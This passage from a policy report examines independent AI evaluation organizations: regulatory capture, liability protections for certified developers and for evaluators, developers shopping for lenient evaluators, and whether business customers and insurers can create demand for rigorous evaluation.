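Scarcity also makes capture more likely, in which companies come to control the people who are supposed to check them. Many qualified evaluators share friends and ideas with developers' staff, and a mandate could turn those ideas into official standards. Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate and bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their close family own shares. They admit they don't yet know how to measure political or ideological bias.

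An oversight body that starts out independent could lose its independence later if a government cut its budget or replaced its leaders after it criticized a favored company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it might be wise to place the body outside government. That would protect it from some of this pressure but make it harder for voters to hold it to account.

### When a certificate protects its owner in court

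Lawmakers can encourage voluntary evaluations by offering developers legal benefits. Connecticut offers "evidentiary support" in civil cases to companies that pass its pilot, so a company can point to its evaluation if it is sued. An earlier version of California's SB 813 went further and might have shielded developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Kalkar and colleagues list no such protection in the law that passed.

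Companies may shop for the most lenient evaluator. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits over a new product, and a certificate would halve that loss, making it worth $50 million. If a strict evaluator would pass the product 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time, applying to the lenient one is worth $17.5 million more on average. The developer could pay a much higher fee and still come out ahead. Once certified, it would also have less reason to fix the product, because each injury would cost it half as much.

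The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would protect evaluators by letting people sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, not for carelessness. Evaluators have some reason to want this protection. Fathom argues that the threat of unlimited claims keeps people out of the profession when there are no clear rules on who is liable for harm caused by an approved system. But if one law shielded developers who had passed an evaluation and another shielded evaluators who had been careless, an injured person might have nobody to sue.

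Lawmakers could stop developers from suing evaluators over honest criticism while still letting victims sue evaluators for careless approval. They could also make a certificate count in court only for the exact version and use the evaluator tested, and let the other side challenge the test. Connecticut's approach is less risky than immunity because other evidence can outweigh a certificate, but it would be safer still if the state, rather than the company, chose which of the five IVOs did the work.

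### Demand from insurers and business customers

Some people in the industry expect demand for evaluations to grow without a mandate. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, reports that businesses using AI want independent assurance they can show to others but have no reliable way to find it. Fathom compares what they lack to the Underwriters Laboratories mark on toasters. Testing, inspection and certification is already a global industry worth more than $400 billion.

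Business customers have created this kind of demand before. Many won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of how the company protects data, although no general law requires one. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2 with a certification for AI agents, including technical tests every three months. The American accountants' institute offers it with AIUC, a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents. Quarterly tests would keep up with new models better than the yearly audit in Illinois.

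Unlike most other readers of an evaluation, insurers lose money if it is too generous. Suppose an insurer covers a hospital's AI system for up to $10 million. A safe system has a 2% chance of causing a claim for the full amount in a year, so its expected claims are $200,000. An unsafe one has a 6% chance, so its expected claims are $600,000. If a lenient evaluator persuades the insurer that the unsafe system is safe, and the insurer charges a premium of $300,000, it loses $300,000 a year on average. After a few such losses, it should stop accepting that evaluator's reports. If the insurer decides whose reports count, the developer can't simply choose a lenient evaluator.

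This works best for harms that are common enough to give insurers a record of claims. An insurer can't learn from experience which evaluator is good at predicting a disaster that has never happened. Policies also cap payouts. If the hospital's system contributed to $1 billion in damage, the insurer would pay 1% of it, so it would have little reason to fund a search for dangers on that scale.

Customers and insurers also have little influence over models that a developer never sells, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the Illinois act requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their published frameworks, so from 2028 auditors will have a legal reason to ask about such models, even when no customer knows they exist.
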